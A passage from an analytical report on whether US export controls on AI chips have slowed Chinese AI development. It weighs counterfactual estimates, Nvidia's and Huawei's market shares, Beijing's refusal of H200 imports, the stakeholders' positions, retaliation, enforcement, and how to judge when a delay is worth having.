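Funding may be the largest of these. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to AI Index figures in Caixin Global. But Chinese budgets may be small partly because of the controls, so subtracting the whole effect of the funding difference would overcorrect.

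The US advantage in talent is smaller than the table suggests. DeepSeek's researchers trained almost entirely in China, and CSIS reports that American researchers have reproduced some of their results. An analyst who assumed that China would have lagged even without the controls, because it lacked good engineers, would underestimate the controls' effect.

Distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder treats the weak cyber results as support for the American accusations. Moonshot has attributed K3's gains to its own changes to the model's design. Other explanations, such as less training on security work, would also fit the results.

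To deal with a missing comparison, economists often use a difference in differences:

effect = change in the restricted group − change in an unrestricted group

This works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the restriction. American developers are a poor comparison group because their spending rose sharply during the same years. European developers are a possible alternative. France's Mistral could buy Nvidia's best chips, yet its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, while an Alibaba model had scored 139.4 a week earlier. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, about three months further back than Kimi. Access to chips isn't enough by itself. But Mistral and Amazon differ from Alibaba and Moonshot in too many ways for the comparison to show how much additional chips would have helped the Chinese companies.

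A simple before-and-after comparison can also mislead. The best Chinese score on Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points between January and July 2025, then did not rise again that year, while the American frontier rose by about 7 points in the last five months. This stall is not good evidence that the US block on the H20 in April slowed Chinese developers, because the government had agreed to license the chip again by the summer and each score is uncertain by about 3 points. Open-weight models then lagged by an average of only four months in early 2026. H200 sales cannot explain that recovery, because Nvidia had not sold any of the chips to China by April 22, as the US commerce secretary confirmed.

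Differences among Chinese companies are more informative. By mid-2022, before any controls, DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s. The only other Chinese companies with that many were four large technology firms. DeepSeek's models came closest to the frontier in early 2025, as we would expect if chips mattered. But High-Flyer had also spent years hiring engineers who could get the most out of its machines, so its stockpile was not its only advantage.

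### What Chinese developers report

In a July 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. DeepSeek's engineers also blamed regulation for the small size of their cluster. A year before the interview, however, Liang had said that High-Flyer had the computing power and "ample R&D budgets" for DeepSeek's research, and that it had always tried to deploy as much computing power as possible.

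Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more optimistic. In February 2025 he told China's leader, Xi Jinping, that recent breakthroughs had eased his concerns about the lack of advanced chipmaking in China and the damage from US controls. Both men had a motive for their claims, since a chip shortage makes DeepSeek's results look more impressive and Huawei sells the Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Liang's statement carries more weight because it fits DeepSeek's decision to spend months of skilled work on saving compute.

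A chip shortage should also affect what developers release and charge. According to She Zongming, Chinese developers released only "Flash" models, which are faster and cheaper, from late July 2026 until Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several flagships in the same period. A company short of chips would favor Flash models because they are cheaper to serve, but so would a company that wants to win customers on price.

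Moonshot's prices are mixed evidence on whether it was short of computing capacity. It charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6 and $15 for K3, but K3 has nearly three times as many parameters, which by itself makes each token more expensive to produce. Moonshot then charged only $10 for K3.1 Pro and offered a faster version at twice the price. A company desperately short of capacity in October would have had little reason to cut the price of its best model by a third.

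The H200 is the hardest case to explain as a simple shortage. Kumar and Sahu report that each of the ten approved Chinese companies could buy up to 75,000 of the chips. The total would be 750,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the compute China could access at the end of 2025. Beijing nevertheless limited the imports, evidently judging that its developers could do without the chips for now, even if the developers wanted them.

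## Weighing the delay against what the controls provoke

Beijing turned away most of the H200s that Washington had cleared for sale, so in 2026 China went without computing power it could have had, but its own chipmakers kept their customers. Critics of the export controls have long argued that shutting Nvidia out has a similar effect, giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market and so shortening the time the controls remain useful.

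### A protected market for Chinese chips

When Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei and its smaller competitors. Those sales pay for new factories, customers find faults in the chips, and programmers write software that runs on them. Once the domestic chips are good enough, withholding American chips from China achieves nothing. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls may already be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers there are learning to use limited computing power more efficiently.

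Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen, as the objection predicts. Its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the share at about 95 percent before the controls, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Kumar and Sahu report that it was under 60 percent by 2025, and that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips had risen from below 10 percent in 2020 to 41 percent. The market research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 34 percent for the first half of 2026, with shipments down 44 percent to 678,000 chips, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports Eric Xu's claim that Huawei's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though Huawei concedes that figures for Nvidia are hard to collect.

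Washington banned some of Nvidia's products and Beijing blocked others, so these shares don't show that Chinese chips won on quality. In *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, Li (2026) describes a market where domestic chips make up more than half of sales but companies still use Nvidia's for the hardest work. The shares also exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

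The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, so a protected market does not immediately raise its output. Buyers already want more chips than the company can produce, so H200 sales in 2026 would have taken few customers from Huawei. Protection works more slowly, by raising prices, which attracts investment, and by giving developers a reason to write software for Huawei's chips. DeepSeek, for example, has released versions of its code libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips, which a developer with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips might never have done. The objection that the controls help Huawei is therefore stronger as a forecast for the end of the decade than as an account of the years since 2022.

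### Beijing's refusals and its companies' orders

In January 2026, when the United States opened the way for H200 sales, Chinese officials told customs agents to block the chips. As of mid-May, Nvidia had not sold one to a Chinese company, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. Some have entered since, and several large internet companies have received about 10,000 each. But about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). (That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter, which would cover only about 80,000 chips.)

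McGuire argued in December 2025 that China's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. If Beijing was holding out for the H200, it should have started buying in January. It could still be waiting for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but a year of refusals fits better with another explanation. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports the view of Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, that Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry. Beijing's reported plan in July was to allow fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training, and to have companies run their models where possible on Chinese chips, which already do that work well.

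The companies themselves want more Nvidia chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia graphics cards that the US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. That is about two-thirds of what Alibaba had planned to spend on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. These orders and prices show that the companies are short of chips rather than money, and Beijing is now causing part of that shortage.

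### What China wanted before 2022

Defenders of the controls usually reply that China would have built its own chip industry anyway. CSIS describes China's 3-5-2 policy, an order that gave government agencies and many state-owned companies three years to stop using foreign technology. In 2020 Huawei was preparing to sell them an AI chip that TSMC would make. The United States then cut Huawei off from TSMC, which helped Nvidia keep Chinese customers it might otherwise have lost.

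The order shows what Beijing wanted, but it didn't cover private companies such as Alibaba, which bought Nvidia's chips freely until the controls began. Without the controls, private buyers would probably have switched from Nvidia much later, if at all. The controls can't have created Beijing's ambition, but they probably brought it more money and customers.

The stronger reply concerns chipmaking machines. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller begins in 2018, when the United States started pressing the Netherlands to keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits, from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Without that pressure, he argues, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably many more later. The Chinese government would have invested more money, and Western companies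 would have invested less because they expected SMIC to drive down profits. Miller thinks SMIC would have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind only TSMC.

Miller cited an official American estimate that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate was much higher, at 800,000, but many of those chips relied on TSMC's silicon or stockpiled memory, so the figure is a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make alone.

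If Miller is right, the two kinds of control depend on each other. The ban on Nvidia's chips leaves a gap in the Chinese market, and the limits on equipment keep Chinese factories from filling it quickly. With free access to EUV machines, China could have replaced Nvidia within a few years, and the objection would have been correct. Even so, Miller concluded in July 2025 that the chip controls "have not seriously slowed" improvements in the quality of Chinese models.

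He was less sure about deployment. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its R1 model, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve everyone, yet media reports suggested that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips were idle. He found the clearest effect outside China, where the only known deal for Huawei's AI chips was for 3,000 in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted the announcement.

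### The main positions and the interests behind them

Nvidia argues that it should be allowed to sell to China because Chinese developers who use its chips also write their software for those chips. Switching takes years. According to CSIS, Google needed two to three years to move its own work from Nvidia's hardware to its TPUs. As long as Chinese developers depend on Nvidia's software, Huawei lacks the users who would improve its own. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, called giving up the market "a disservice to our country". Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* sets out the same case but, as its title indicates, disagrees with it.

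We can estimate what this strategy would cost the United States. Suppose Nvidia had sold China three million H200s in 2026, the number in McGuire's scenario. By the middle count, China's computing power at the end of the year would have been 7.7 million H100-equivalents instead of 4.7 million, and the American advantage would have fallen from 7.7-fold to 4.7-fold. In the basic case, that shortens China's lag by

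ln(7.7/4.7) / ln 12 = 0.20 years

or about two and a half months. In exchange, the United States would get continued Chinese dependence on Nvidia, but only if Beijing allowed it, and so far Beijing hasn't.

Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest, since McGuire estimates that it earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue from China before the controls. The company has also stopped making the argument. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, the cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognizes that national security is "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

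Anthropic wants strict controls imposed early. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it told the Commerce Department that AI as capable as a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could arrive by 2027, and that the first country to have it would gain a decisive advantage. On that view, a delay in 2026 or 2027 is worth far more than one in 2032. Anthropic also warned that countries limited to older chips could soon pay ten times as much for training. In the basic case, that would set back a developer with a fixed budget by 11 months.

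Anthropic's evidence that the controls already work is weaker. Anthropic cites data from Epoch AI in which, from late 2021, American developers increased their training compute fivefold each year and Chinese developers only threefold, after years in which China had been catching up. But China's slowdown began almost a year before the first chip rule, so the rule can't have started it. Anthropic also stands to gain from strict controls, because it competes with the Chinese developers they restrict and needs the same scarce chips.

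McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that sells neither chips nor models, reaches the same conclusion by comparing chips. He found from Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans that Nvidia's best chip was five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. If Huawei is falling behind, the controls aren't creating a competitor, and there is no reason to relax them. The weak point is the step from hardware to models, since Chinese models lag by only two to eight months despite the large difference in chips.

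CSIS supports the controls but expects less of them. It says they can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese chipmaking and smuggling, and that even very aggressive controls are unlikely to give the United States a lead of more than a year or two. It considers strict rules with large loopholes and weak enforcement the worst option, because the country suffers nearly all the policy's drawbacks and gets little delay. CSIS says that general support funded the report and that no sponsor contributed directly, but this doesn't identify the general donors.

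*Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), from the research firm Rhodium Group, lists five assumptions behind US policy, the first being that controls will throttle Chinese chip production. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC can still make fairly advanced chips by running wafers through its older lithography machines several times. This ruins more chips, but the state can pay for the waste, and the factory gets better with practice. At the time of the report, the Dutch and Japanese governments had refused to stop their companies from servicing machines already in China. Goujon and colleagues write that if the aim is to buy time, that time "could be evaporating".

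That argument dates from February 2025 and has held up fairly well. Huawei's output grew faster than most forecasters expected. But the argument's main example was silicon, and the shortage then moved to memory, where Chinese factories were further behind, so a country that solves one chipmaking problem may just face another.

### Lost sales, retaliation and enforcement

Less revenue from China could mean less money for American research. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November 2026 rule on rented chips could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, Technopolis News reports. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expects no overall loss because other customers are waiting for its newer chips. She is probably right in a year when supply limits sales, since Nvidia can sell the chips that don't go to China to other customers. If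 demand elsewhere weakened, Nvidia would lose revenue.

Dutch and Japanese equipment makers warned their governments that if they stopped servicing machines in China, Chinese engineers trained on the same machines would take over. The companies would then lose the business and no longer see what Chinese factories are doing.

China has also retaliated by restricting exports of materials. In December 2024, the day after Washington announced its restriction on high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. In October 2025, less than two weeks after BIS extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it, Beijing greatly expanded its controls on rare earths. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Retaliation thus led the United States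 to suspend part of its own controls, as well as depriving it of some supplies.

After the rule on rented chips came out, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry complained that Washington was interfering in China's trade with other countries, as Xinhua reports in *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

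Other countries also have complaints. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have limited most countries to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips each through 2027 unless they met further conditions. Only eighteen close partners, not including Switzerland, would have had unrestricted access. The rule's narrower replacement still affects shipments to five countries. Nvidia itself reportedly now requires foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes those companies as scrambling to adjust. Governments whose industries suffer have less reason to help enforce American rules.

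The United States needs that help because its own enforcement agency is small. In early 2025, BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to cover all controlled technologies and every restricted country. CSIS reports that The Information had by then found at least eight smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million, for a combined value of more than four times the BIS budget.

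Licensed sales are hard to police too. In October 2026 a Chinese university with military ties bought H200s despite being on a US blacklist, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify where their chips are. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) expresses doubt that export controls alone could slow Chinese AI for long, even if enforcement improved.

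### When a delay is worth having

A longer lead is valuable only if something depends on the extra months. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders need six months to repair them. If a rival gets the same capability four months later, it has two months to attack before the repairs are done. If export controls extend the lead to seven months, defenders can finish the repairs first. But if the lead was already ten months, three more would not help the defenders.

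The benefit of a delay depends on what the leader does with the time. The leader can use it to be careful. When Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks, it took less risk than it would have with a Chinese competitor six weeks behind. CSIS instead envisions using the time to reach human-level AI first and turn that into a lasting advantage.

It also depends on when the important capability arrives, because a control loses force as the rival builds its own chips. Imagine a control that slows the rival's yearly growth in compute from fourfold to twofold. In the basic case, this adds

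ln 2 / ln 12 = 0.28 years

or 3.3 months of delay for every year it lasts. After four years, about the time it takes to build an advanced chip plant, domestic production takes over and the rival makes up the lost ground at the same speed. The table compares imposing this control now with waiting three years.

| Years until the capability arrives | Delay if imposed now (months) | Delay if imposed in three years (months) |
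|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 |

The early control is better if the capability arrives within about five and a half years; otherwise the late one is. The numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about chips can disagree about policy. Someone who expects powerful AI by 2027, as Anthropic did, should want controls in place early. Someone who expects it in the 2030s has more reason to favor keeping China dependent for now, as Nvidia proposed, and cutting it off later.

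The late option lets the rival buy as many chips as it likes until the cutoff and keep them afterward. It also relies on surprise, and the memory restriction leaked in time for Huawei to stockpile. CSIS compares this to debating a surprise attack and then settling on an attack without the surprise. Long before the leak, two Chinese chipmakers bought American equipment they had no immediate use for, on the principle of "buy everything you can, while you can", and it later went to SMIC. The Chinese government has been preparing for a cutoff since before 2022, so it won't wait for the next one before it builds factories.

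Rented computing power is an exception, because nobody can stockpile it. A Chinese company that loses access to a data center in Malaysia keeps its trained models but none of the chips. So if BIS enforces the November 2026 rule, it could work even though it comes late and everyone in the industry already knew about the gap.

### What to record

In September 2022, a few weeks before the first chip rule, US national security adviser Jake Sullivan called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. That aim specifies no size or end date for the lead, so almost any result can count as a success or a failure. An assessor can avoid this by writing down four things in advance.

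| What to record | How to state it | What it depends on in the Chinese case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected delay | A range in months, with the gap assumed without controls | About 6 of the basic case's 11 months if that gap would have been threefold |
| How long it lasts | The year in which domestic supply should meet demand | How fast Chinese factories expand production of high-bandwidth memory |
| Cost | Lost sales minus what other buyers take, plus retaliation and enforcement | Demand for Nvidia's chips elsewhere, and China's exports of critical materials |
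| Signs that it has ended | Events that outsiders can observe | Prices, Huawei's exports and large training runs |

Prices are the quickest of these signs to check. If an H200 server in China sold for the American price, the shortage would be over, unless Beijing had closed the price gap by letting in the chips from Hong Kong. Huawei's exports would be a clearer sign. The company can't yet meet demand at home, so large foreign sales would suggest it had chips to spare, although Beijing could also order some exports for political reasons. Training runs would be the most direct evidence. If a Chinese developer trained two successive generations of near-frontier models entirely on Chinese chips, further restrictions on Nvidia's chips would delay that developer very little.
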